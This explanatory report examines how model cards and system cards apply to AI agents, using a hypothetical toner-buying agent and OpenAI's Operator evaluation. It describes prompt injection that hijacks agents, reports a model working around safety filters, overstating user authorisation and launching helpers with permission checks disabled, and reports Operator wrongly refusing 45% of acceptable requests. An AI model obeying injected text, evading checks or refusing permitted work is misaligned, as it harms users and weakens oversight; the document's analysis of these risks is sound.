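# Transparency documentation for AI agents: how model cards and system cards extend to systems that take actions

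## Model cards, system cards and AI agents: what each one is

Model cards and system cards are documents in which the developers of an artificial intelligence (AI) system describe what it is for, how they tested it and where it fails. A model card covers one trained model, while a system card covers a model or product as released, together with the safeguards around it. Researchers and companies developed both formats between 2018 and 2023, when most AI systems gave a person an output, such as a label, a score or a paragraph of text, and left that person to act on it. An AI agent takes some of those actions itself. Given a goal, it chooses its own steps and carries them out with software, for example by filling in an order form, sending an email or editing a file.

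Agents can cause harm without a person acting on their output. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, gives a security example. A chatbot can write malicious code, but the damage usually comes when a human runs it, whereas an agent can break into a website directly. Someone who reads a wrong answer has a chance to catch it, but an agent's wrong step may take effect before anyone reads anything. The older documents mostly assume that a person decides whether to act on the output. Agents weaken that assumption, some much more than others.

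### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model card. The paper, by nine researchers, most of them at Google, appeared at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. Companies were then selling trained models for use in hiring, medicine and policing with almost no information on how well they worked or for whom. The errors came to light later, through the people they affected. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, which nothing in the documentation would have warned a buyer about.

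Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record, and that the model's test results be "disaggregated", meaning broken down by group. Testing by group had precedents outside computing. Crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics were introduced only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring drug trial results by age, race and gender.

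"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also calls for results for combinations of groups. It illustrates the need with a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. A table with one row for women and one for Black employees would not have shown that Black women were excluded from both jobs.

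The two-page model card was intended for a wide range of readers: machine-learning practitioners, developers of competing models, programmers building products on a model's predictions, organisations deciding whether to adopt the model, policymakers, and the people it affects, who might use the card to seek a remedy. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord (2024), in *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, relay a concern that such documentation suits practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs.

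The proposed card has nine sections:

1. Model details: who built the model, when, which version and type it is, its licence, and where to send questions.
2. Intended use: the uses and users that the developers had in mind, and the uses they consider out of scope.
3. Factors: the groups of people, instruments (a type of camera, say) and environments (poor light) that may change performance.
4. Metrics: the measures of performance, the decision thresholds, and how the developers estimated uncertainty.
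5. Evaluation data: the test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, and any processing beforehand.
6. Training data: the same detail where possible, or at least how groups are distributed in the data if the data are proprietary.
7. Quantitative analyses: the results, for each factor alone and for factors in combination.
8. Ethical considerations: sensitive data, bearing on human life and safety, foreseeable harms, and steps taken against them.
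9. Caveats and recommendations: remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the tests.

One of the proposal's two example cards described a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its developers meant it for casual uses, such as finding the smiling pictures in an album. The card ruled out emotion detection because the annotators had labelled how faces looked and could not know what the people felt. The test photographs came from CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity faces, in which third-party annotators had labelled gender and age as they perceived them.

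The card reported four error rates, and the main results concern two of them. The false discovery rate is the share of "smiling" predictions that are wrong, or FP / (FP + TP), where FP is the number of false positives and TP is the number of true positives. The false negative rate is the share of real smiles that the model misses, or FN / (FN + TP), where FN is the number of false negatives. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, so many of the older men whom the model marked as smiling were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate. A single accuracy figure would have hidden both differences. The card also disclosed that the dataset had no labels for race or skin type, which earlier research had linked to disproportionate errors.

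The other card covered a toxicity classifier from Perspective API, a service of Google's sister company Jigsaw. The classifier scores how likely people are to find an online comment toxic. The testers inserted different identity terms into template sentences, so that each group appeared in both toxic and harmless comments. For each term, they measured how well the scores separated the toxic comments from the harmless ones. Version 1 did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", but version 5 performed far more evenly after work to reduce the bias. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that a card applies to only one version of a model and needs updating with every release.

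According to the toxicity card, the developers intended the classifier to support human moderators, not for fully automated moderation. This line matters more for agents than it probably did to the card's first readers, because it concerns who acts on an output. The format therefore had a place for that question, but the entry was only a statement of intent, which the customer could follow or ignore.

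Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise the format enough to prevent misleading results, so they recommended outside audits alongside it. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) later found in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* that practice fell well short of even the voluntary format.

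### Datasheets and FactSheets

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a related document, the datasheet for datasets, which describes the data that go into a model. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) draws on the datasheet's headings, which cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and processing, suitable uses, and maintainers. Mitchell and colleagues treated datasheets and model cards as complements. A datasheet can explain an error that a model card only records, for instance by showing that the training photographs include few older men.

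IBM's FactSheets, along with system cards, extended documentation to trustworthiness and the risks of deployment, according to *Knowledge Cards* (2026). Bhat and colleagues describe a method for deciding what a FactSheet should contain, in which the people involved at each stage of development answer concrete questions about that stage, instead of one team filling in a fixed template at the end.

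### From the model to the product: system cards

Models usually reach the public as part of a larger system. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the familiar comparison with an engine, which can't go anywhere without a chassis, wheels and steering. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives a more exact example. An image classifier, which predicts what is in a picture, can help flag harmful content in one system and help choose which posts a person sees in another. The model card could be identical in both cases, even though the effects on people would be very different.

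Meta's *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Procope, Cheema and colleagues, February 2022) proposed a card for a whole system, giving an overview of its components, how they interact, and how the system uses different pieces of data, including protected information. The pilot card covered the ranking of the Instagram feed, in which models order the unseen posts from accounts that a person follows. Meta acknowledged that a card dates quickly because its systems change constantly, that simplifying a technical account can make it false, and that too much detail could help an attacker. In June 2023 the company released 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram, which also explain the controls that users have. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) describes the cards as accessible to people without deep technical knowledge.

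In March 2022, within weeks of Meta's pilot, Gursoy and Kakadiaris used the same name for a different document, the scorecard from a formal audit of automated decision systems, such as software that predicts reoffending or credit risk. They set out 56 criteria in a grid of four rows (data, model, code, system) and four columns (development, assessment, mitigation, assurance). The scorecard shows each criterion as an arc in a set of concentric circles, coloured from red for the worst result to green for the best. A system that runs without human oversight fails the human oversight criterion whatever its application, and even a low-risk system needs some way for a person to overrule it.

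System cards from other developers of large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) came to resemble OpenAI's most. In 2022 OpenAI published a risk document for its image generator, DALL·E 2. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI harms, preserves the opening lines, in which OpenAI promises "initial findings on potential risks" and an account of the mitigations in place during a limited preview. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, went much further. In a footnote, the company explains that "system" includes use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model. More than 50 outside experts took part, and the card covers risks from invented facts and hate speech to weapons, cybersecurity and economic disruption.

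The card compared an early version of GPT-4, with minimal safety measures, against the version at launch, to show roughly the effect of the extra training and safeguards. OpenAI concluded that this training and these safeguards made the model significantly safer but remained "brittle in some cases". The card also includes an early test of agent-like behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, made a preliminary check of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help, and the conclusion was that it probably could not yet.

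Later cards show why documenting the whole system was useful. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes several safeguards that sit outside the image model. ChatGPT can refuse to write a prompt on a sensitive subject, and separate classifiers check the prompts. A card for the image model alone could easily have left these out. By April 2026, an image product could also take actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) covers a product with a "thinking mode" that uses tools and live web search data before it produces an image.

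So readers can't learn much about a document from the name "system card" alone. Sidhpurwala and colleagues list what the large companies publish under it. OpenAI's cards cover capabilities, limits, safety tests and outside evaluations. Anthropic's follow the company's own policy for scaling up models safely and include extensive adversarial testing. Meta's explain to ordinary users how a feed works. Microsoft publishes similar information as "Transparency Notes", while Google keeps the name "model card" and adds separate safety documents. Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect this to confuse organisations that try to compare products, which seems right, since a guide to the Instagram feed and a report on weapons risk contain different kinds of information. For agents, the relevant kind is the one OpenAI and Anthropic publish, in which the developer reports on risks, tests and safeguards.

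### What makes a system an agent

The term "agent" also lacks a standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents*, which sets two companies' definitions side by side. OpenAI defines agents by what they do for the user, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by what directs the work, as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

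Staufer and colleagues needed only a rule for which products to include in their index, so they took four properties from earlier work and added a practical test for three of them.

Autonomy means that the system can make consequential decisions without continuous user input. It must handle most of a task independently, though it may still turn to a person on critical points. The system must also pursue complex goals, breaking an objective as loose as "make money" into smaller steps. To meet this criterion, it must reliably make at least three tool calls by itself, working from a general description of the task. Action on an environment means that the system changes something beyond the conversation, which in practice requires permission to alter things on a computer and a choice of tools. Generality is the ability to cope with vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

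The thresholds, including the one at three tool calls, are working conventions. Generality is the least settled item on the list. Lassiter and Bent sort agents by five dimensions, which include learning and consistency over time but not generality. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent even more loosely, as software that contains at least one AI model, operates in an environment and takes actions there. This looser definition seems safer for deciding what needs documenting, because an agent that can only issue refunds is not general but still moves money.

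### Tools, write access and the harness

A tool is anything outside the model that the agent can call, such as a browser, a terminal or a payment service. A model asked about tomorrow's trains can look up the timetable if it has a browser, but without tools it can answer only from its training data. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, so what an agent can access depends partly on what its user or deployer connects to it.

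Write access is permission to change something. For example, an agent needs it to cancel meetings in a calendar, but not to read them. Staufer and colleagues use this distinction to separate browser agents that complete transactions from ordinary web search in a chatbot, which mostly retrieves and summarises information.

The harness, sometimes called a "scaffold", is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory, permissions, checks and records. The model family doesn't determine what an agent can access or when it needs approval. For example, two products in the index, ChatGPT Agent and HubSpot's Breeze, a builder for business agents, both run on OpenAI models. ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, can use the open web, and asks the user before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Breeze agents act mainly on a company's internal databases and tools.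 The business that sets up a Breeze agent decides whether its actions need approval, and an agent that starts automatically when a record changes can run in the background without approval.

### Levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by what is left for the user to do. At every level, they imagine an agent with the same model, the same tools and the same request for help working out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

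| Level | User's role | How the same request plays out |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries and summarises reports when asked. |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over at any point. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user which literature to pursue. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over. |
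| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only when it needs something, such as a login or the user's consent to a consequential step. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can watch the activity log and has an emergency off-switch. |

Their main claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Designers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. They also separate autonomy from the power to act. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can be highly autonomous if it runs unattended all day, while an agent with dozens of tools that keeps asking for feedback has more power but less autonomy. Stating an agent's level is therefore of little use unless the document also lists its tools.

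Products in the index spread across the scale. ChatGPT Agent ranges from L2 to L4. Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity, is at L4 to L5 because once a user starts a task, it continues without the pauses for approval that ChatGPT Agent makes. Breeze is at L1 to L3 while someone designs an agent and can reach L5 once that agent is running. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method companies can use to sort their own agents by risk, also adopts the scale and calls for stricter governance at higher levels.

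Measuring the level is harder than defining it. Feng and colleagues suggest running the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adding user involvement round by round until it passes a chosen success rate. The level is set by the least involvement the agent needs to pass, so it depends partly on the agent's capability. A weak agent whose developer lets it run unsupervised would fail the early rounds and get a low level, or none, although it is L5 by their definition. For disclosure, the developer's account of when the agent stops and asks is probably more useful than the measured level.

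### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their email, and one message contains an instruction to forward all invoices to an outside address. A chatbot with no tools would at worst produce a bad summary, but an agent with write access to the mailbox may forward the invoices. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the user's computer.

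Staufer and colleagues report that in 2025 security researchers found several such weaknesses in Comet. Some could make the browser follow text on a malicious web page as if it were a command. Others allowed specially built web addresses to extract data from services the user had connected. Two of the five browser agents in the index had documented vulnerabilities of this kind.

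## What goes missing when a model card describes an agent

One example is an office agent that buys printer toner. When a colleague emails that the second-floor printer has run out, the agent reads the message, works out which cartridge the printer takes, finds the cheapest one online, pays with a saved company card and records the purchase in the company ledger. It can also send email, for instance to chase a late delivery. Three organisations are involved. The developer trained the model, a software firm (the builder) wrote the harness, and the company using the agent (the deployer) connected the mailbox, payment card and ledger.

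Suppose the builder of this imaginary agent chose a real model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind recommends the model for "general-purpose, production-ready agents" in its model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). An office manager deciding whether to trust the agent with company money would reasonably start with that card.

Much of that card consists of references to older cards. To find Google's list of forbidden uses, the manager has to go back through Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) to *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Google's headings also differ from the nine that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, so the table below sorts Google's material, including the older cards, under those nine.

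| Section | What Google provides | What the office manager still can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | The developer, the date and the parent model. The model takes in text, images, audio and video, and returns text. | Which harness turns that text into clicks and payments, and who answers for a wrong order |
| Intended use | Agents, software engineering and "complex knowledge workflows", with a short list of prohibited uses | Whether the agent may spend without asking, how much, and at which shops |
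| Factors | A comparison of safety in languages other than English | Whether a cluttered shop page, a full mailbox or an extra tool changes the results |
| Metrics | Mostly success rates and rankings | What a failure costs, and whether anyone can reverse it |
| Evaluation data | The names of benchmarks for office work, computer use, coding and science | Whether any test resembled this company's purchases or used its ledger software |
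| Training data | Broad categories, such as web documents, code, licensed data and user data | What the agent reads on the job, including mail and card details, and what it keeps |
| Quantitative analyses | Changes since the previous model in content safety, tone and unjustified refusals | How often the finished agent buys the wrong cartridge or pays twice |
| Ethical considerations | Policies against six kinds of harmful content, and tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons | How the agent treats shops, suppliers and colleagues |
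| Caveats | Invented facts, jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), slowness and timeouts | Whether a timeout at the checkout makes the agent pay again |

Google could supply some of the missing information. The safety figures, for example, are given as changes from Gemini 3.7 Flash. Multilingual safety got 5.4 percentage points worse, and readers can't work out the current rate without knowing the earlier one. (Google's staff checked the flagged answers by hand and found that nearly all were false alarms or not egregious.) But most of the right-hand column covers things a model developer can't know. There are six gaps in all, and a better form could close only some of them.

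### The model is only part of the agent

Gemini 3.8 Flash produces text, and the builder's harness makes a purchase by converting some of that text into a click on a payment button. Different agents can run on the same company's models, as ChatGPT Agent and Breeze do on OpenAI's. Two agents that buy toner could likewise share a model and its card yet behave very differently, for instance because only one harness asks for approval or rejects an order above a certain price.

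Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found out in the spring of 2026 how much the harness matters. Many of them complained that the agent had got worse. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes in its products:

- On March 4 its engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning, to make the agent faster.
- On March 26 they introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for over an hour. From then on, the software deleted the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its steps.
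- On April 16 they added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. In one evaluation, this cost two models 3%.

Anthropic reversed all three by April 20. The API, which other companies' software uses to call the same models, was unaffected, so the models' cards would have needed no correction even though the product was worse for weeks. These failures affected quality, and nobody lost money to a fake shop, but a change to a spending limit or an approval step would be just as invisible in a model card.

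### Nobody can list the uses in advance

Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of listing out-of-scope uses, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", from warning labels on food and toys. This works for a model with one job. But they also let developers define intended uses as broadly as they like, and Google's suggested uses for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash include "multi-week enterprise processes", which could cover almost any office work. Google's prohibited uses do little to narrow that range, since they cover illegal activity, attacks on security, misinformation, and sexual, violent or hateful material. An agent assigned to buy toner could order a ten-year supply because the bulk price per page is lowest without violating any of these prohibitions.

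An agent's developer can't list in advance all the data the agent will need. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app's developer knows beforehand which data the app needs, so the phone can ask for permission at installation. An agent works out what it needs while it runs, partly from what its tools return. If a travel-booking tool requests "relevant" user data without specifying which data, the agent may hand over more than the booking requires.

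Asking the user is also unreliable. Wu and colleagues had 205 people train an imagined assistant by deciding which data it could share in various scenarios, and participants often permitted too much or too little. The team then built a system that predicted people's decisions correctly 85.1% of the time. The decisions were hypothetical, and people might take more care with their own credit card. Still, a list of permitted actions looks more practical than a list of intended uses, because the company can limit each order to $100 even if it doesn't know what the agent will try to buy.

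### Accuracy scores leave out whether an error can be undone

Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 30.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating business workflows, up from 17.0% for the previous model. On OSWorld-2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, the score rose from 33.8% to 47.9%. These are large gains within a month, but they leave plenty of room for failure, and the manager can't tell from the scores what a failed attempt leaves behind. The AutomationBench tasks are also private, which helps keep them out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking whether any of them involve paying for something.

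Suppose two agents that order toner are both 95% accurate, each completing 950 out of 1,000 orders correctly. One fails by abandoning the basket, which wastes a few minutes of someone's time. The other sometimes pays a fraudulent shop. The expected loss per order is the sum of *p* × *c* over every kind of failure, where *p* is the probability of a failure and *c* is the loss it causes. That loss depends heavily on whether anyone can reverse the action. A bookkeeper can usually correct a ledger entry, and a bank might return a payment, but an email is very hard to take back.

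*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates four properties that a single score runs together:

- Consistency: the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness: performance declines gradually, not abruptly, when conditions get worse.
- Predictability: the agent can recognise when it is likely to fail.
- Safety: the harm stays within acceptable bounds even when the agent does fail.

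Other industries set targets for the worst failures separately from average performance. US aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The chance of at least one error also grows with repetition. If the toner agent gets 95% of orders right and its errors are independent, the chance of 20 correct orders in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

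The original model card allowed for errors that matter differently to different people. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that the operators of a surveillance system may care most about the faces it misses, while the people it watches care more about false matches. They asked developers to report both rates and explain which they had prioritized. The developer of a smile detector can measure both rates itself, but Google can't calculate what a wrong toner order costs, because that depends on the shop's returns policy and the company's bank.

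### The agent affects people who never chose it

The agent affects people and businesses that don't use it, including the shops it visits and the people whose mail it reads or answers. The colleague who keeps the ledger may not know that software writes some of the entries.

A shop has a direct interest in which model does the buying. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as shoppers in a mock online store. Offered the same products, the three models produced very different market shares. Developers have since replaced all three, so those particular preferences are out of date, but a toner seller could still gain or lose customers because an agent's builder switched models.

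Mitchell and colleagues hoped affected people would use model cards to seek remedies. A shop can't do this, however good the card is, unless it knows which agent placed the order and therefore which card applies. According to Staufer and colleagues, Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that AI assistants fetching content for a user "work just like a human assistant". OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in the index to sign each web request cryptographically, which lets the receiving site check the signature against a published key.

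### Tools and models change after publication

Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list, includes a new card for each of four successive Flash models, dated between May 19 and September 2, 2026. A builder who always moved to the newest model would have changed the toner agent's model three times in those 15 weeks.

Tools change with much less notice. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the version histories of 515 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents through MCP. By the latest versions, the maintainers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and retired another 22.1%. The team also checked a separate group of remotely hosted servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

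To measure the effect on agents, Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the tools on 123 servers, imitating the changes they had found. They then tested 12 models on 201 tasks with different versions of the tools. GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Added and modified tools caused the drops, while removing redundant tools made almost no difference. The exact size of the drop is somewhat uncertain, since the rewritten tools were simulations (many real old versions no longer ran) and newer models may be less affected. The evidence for the turnover itself is stronger because it comes from real version histories.

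A public history of an agent's tools would help keep its documentation current, but the official MCP registry doesn't provide one. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the registry taken in August 2026, covers 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. None of the records includes the definitions of the server's tools, because the registry's format has no field for them. If the supplier of the ledger software redefines "amount" to exclude tax, the toner agent may start making wrong entries even though Google, the builder and the company have changed nothing.

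### No single author knows enough

Staufer and colleagues analysed who controls each layer of an agent: the model, the tools, the agent's design and its deployment. They compared the three products described earlier, as they stood at the end of 2025.

OpenAI comes closest to knowing everything about its own agent, because it controls both the model and the harness of ChatGPT Agent and can see how people deploy it. It has also published a system card for the agent itself, with tests that include jailbreaks, invented facts, cybersecurity and autonomy. Even so, the agent answers questions and acts on websites from the same chat window, so a user may not expect a particular request to have consequences outside the chat.

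Perplexity has direct access to the environment Comet works in, because Comet is the browser. Yet Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluations, benchmark results or outside tests for it, though Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection. A new documentation format wouldn't have solved this problem, because Perplexity could already have tested Comet and published the results in any format.

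HubSpot controls how a Breeze agent's steps fit together, but not the model or much of the configuration, and it can't anticipate every use. Its business customers can't inspect the model. HubSpot's published safety information mostly covers compliance with security and privacy standards. The company also reports a penetration test, in which hired specialists look for ways to break in, but gives neither the method nor the results.

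The toner agent is most like Breeze. Google knows how it trained and tested the model. The builder knows the instructions, tools and approval steps, and the company knows the payment card's limit and who relies on the ledger. None of them controls the shop's website. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers and regulators, since no one party is clearly responsible for the whole system. The Claude Code episode suggests that faults in such a system could be hard to trace. Anthropic makes both the model and the harness, and it still took over a week to find the bug that deleted the agent's reasoning. A builder using another company's model would have less information to work with.

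### How far an adapted card would help

Mitchell and colleagues called the nine sections of a model card neither complete nor exhaustive, expected people to tailor them, and described model cards as "flexible in both scope and specificity". On this view, documenting an agent requires some extra fields rather than a new kind of document.

The practitioners interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) want each agent to have a card with fields for its owner or deployer, the tools it interacts with, its autonomy level and its expected behaviour. They also ask for evidence of "least privilege", which means that the agent can reach only the data and tools it needs. The toner agent, for instance, should have its own restricted access to the ledger rather than the office manager's full login.

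Fields like these would supply most of the missing information about the harness, tools and permissions. They would also make open-ended use less of a problem, because readers could see what the agent can do even if nobody can predict what it will be asked to do. Another field could state which actions can be reversed, by whom and for how long. A contact address would help shops and other outsiders a little, provided they can identify the agent.

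Change after publication is harder to deal with. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a profile for deployed agents that becomes invalid when something material changes, which is better than a date at the top of the page. But somebody has to notice the change, and the ledger supplier may not announce it. The paper also sets minimum standards that an agent must meet regardless of its average performance.

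Adding fields to a model card helps least with the problem that different parties hold different information. An agent's builder can add a heading for the model's training data and still have nothing to put under it. Letting each party write its own part is a partial solution. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, for example, treat the model card as a subsection of the system card or as a document it links to. That would put Google's tests and the company's spending limit in one place. The office manager still could not learn from it how the model behaves with this harness and these tools, unless somebody had tested the combination or results for the model carry over to the agent.

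Researchers and companies have responded to these gaps in four main ways, and several support more than one. Some would extend the developer's system card to cover actions, since the developer knows the model best and already runs extensive tests. Others want a standard agent card for every deployed agent, so buyers can compare products from different builders. A more technical approach is to publish descriptions that other software can read before interacting with an agent. Finally, some would rely less on descriptions of any kind and more on reports of what agents have done.

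## Extending the developer's system card to cover actions

The reason to build on the system card is that a developer has access nobody else has. Before a release, it can run an agent with the safeguards switched off, see what goes wrong, add safeguards and repeat the same tasks. If the results are bad, it can delay the release, limit it to a few users or drop a feature. Outside testers can do some of this, but only if the developer gives them access. A customer, such as the office manager with the toner agent, normally gets only the finished product.

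Reporting results with and without safeguards shows how much of an agent's safety comes from the model itself. Suppose a developer reports only that its agent made no serious mistakes in 100 purchases. The model may have made none, or an approval step may have caught them all. A builder who puts the same model in a new harness needs to know which, because the approval step doesn't come with the model.

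The developer can also monitor how its own staff use a model before anyone else has it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases the model launched helper agents with their permission checks disabled. In these incidents, the model was trying to finish the user's task. They made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, so an outsider running a few hundred tests would probably never have seen one.

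### How OpenAI sorted Operator's actions

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) was the first full system card for an agent that acts on the open web. Operator, released in January 2025 as a research preview, carried out tasks in a browser, such as ordering groceries or booking a table. Its model read screenshots and used a cursor and keyboard. OpenAI brought these abilities into ChatGPT Agent six months later. Operator's scores are out of date because current agents are far more capable, but the evaluation method is still useful.

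OpenAI first separated tasks (what the user wants) from actions (the steps the agent takes). Buying shoes is a task, while searching for them, going to the checkout and paying are actions. OpenAI graded both by how much they could harm the user or others and how easily someone could undo the harm.

The safeguard depended on the grade. Operator had to ask for confirmation before it completed a purchase, sent an email or deleted a calendar event. On sensitive sites such as webmail, OpenAI added "watch mode", which paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Operator was supposed to refuse some tasks, including banking transactions and stock trades.

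OpenAI also sorted harm by its source. The user might ask for something harmful, the model might make a mistake, or a website might use prompt injection to take control of the agent. This division is practical because the main remedies differ: refusals for harmful requests, confirmations for mistakes, and extra training and monitoring for hostile websites. Some safeguards cover more than one source. For example, a confirmation before an email is sent can stop a misaddressed message as well as one triggered by prompt injection.

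The three sources don't include the builder of a harness, since OpenAI had built Operator's harness itself. This omission became a problem within two months, when OpenAI offered the model to selected outside developers in March 2025 and added a section to the card about the new risks. Those developers could change the system message (the standing instructions a model receives), which made jailbreaks easier. They could also run the model outside a browser, where a successful prompt injection might do more damage. The model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, and OpenAI recommended human oversight.

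OpenAI had testers check whether the model skipped confirmations or made harmful mistakes in these new settings. They found that the existing safeguards helped, but mistakes and misuse remained possible. The added section contains no new error or confirmation rates, so anyone building a product with the model in 2025 had a warning about the risks but figures only for OpenAI's own product.

### How many serious mistakes would remain

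To measure ordinary mistakes, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the errands it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were possibly severe or to some degree irreversible:

- The model sent an email to the wrong recipient.
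- It removed email labels in bulk by mistake, on two occasions.
- It put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication.
- It ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service.

This mistake in setting a reminder could have made somebody miss a dose, even though setting reminders seems about as low-risk as anything an assistant does. Grading risk by type of action makes this kind of harm easy to overlook.

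According to OpenAI, confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If that reduction applies to the five worst errors, their rate falls from 5% of tasks to 0.5%. Someone who gave the agent five tasks a day would then run into a serious error about every 40 days.

A sample of 100 tasks is too small to estimate the starting rate precisely. The standard exact method (Clopper–Pearson) gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6% to 11%. With the same 90% reduction, between about 1,600 and 11,000 serious errors per million tasks would remain. That range accounts only for chance, and real users may also have asked for different things from those OpenAI expected.

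The 90% figure is harder to assess, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at it. In a separate test of 607 tasks, covering 20 categories of risky action, the agent asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it. But a confirmation prevents a mistake only if the user notices that something is wrong. As a rough model, the reduction in risk is *r* × *u*, where *r* is the share of risky actions for which the agent asks and *u* is the share of mistakes that the user then catches. (This assumes that mistakes are equally common whether or not the agent asks.)

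With *r* at 0.92, a 90% reduction requires users to catch about 98% of the mistakes they are shown. A careful person might catch that many wrong addresses on short emails, but someone who has approved the last 50 requests without finding a problem probably won't. If users catch only half, the reduction is 46%, and 27,000 serious errors per million tasks remain. OpenAI's tests are good evidence that confirmations help, but they don't give an office much idea of how many wrong orders to expect.

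### Refusals and hostile websites

In an internal test, Operator refused 97% of harmful tasks specific to agents, such as buying illegal goods. An agent that refused everything would score 100%, so OpenAI also reported how often Operator refused acceptable requests. On a standard test originally developed for ChatGPT, it wrongly refused 45% of them, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model OpenAI based it on. The rate for everyday browser tasks may have been different. OpenAI said it had deliberately made the first release especially cautious.

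OpenAI tested for prompt injection with 31 scenarios that had each fooled some earlier version of the model. Without any protection, the model was susceptible to 62% of them. Adding instructions to the prompt reduced this to 47%, and the final model was susceptible to 23%, or about seven scenarios. Staff reviewed the results by hand and judged only one remaining case truly concerning.

These three percentages are a good example of what a developer can contribute, since they show how much each layer of protection achieved. They aren't estimates of how often a real attack would succeed. OpenAI chose scenarios that had worked before, which probably makes the unprotected model look worse than it would against typical attacks, but the set can't include attacks nobody had thought of yet.

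OpenAI also built a separate monitor that watched the screen and paused Operator when it detected a possible prompt injection. The monitor caught 76 of 77 attempts taken from red-teaming sessions, in which testers deliberately attack a system. It also wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. Most web pages contain no attack, so even this rate could produce many more false alarms than real ones. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every real one, and users might learn to click past the warning.

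After one red-teaming session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. That speed is one reason to leave this work to the developer. But the earlier 79% rate may better indicate how well the monitor would detect a new kind of attack on its first day.

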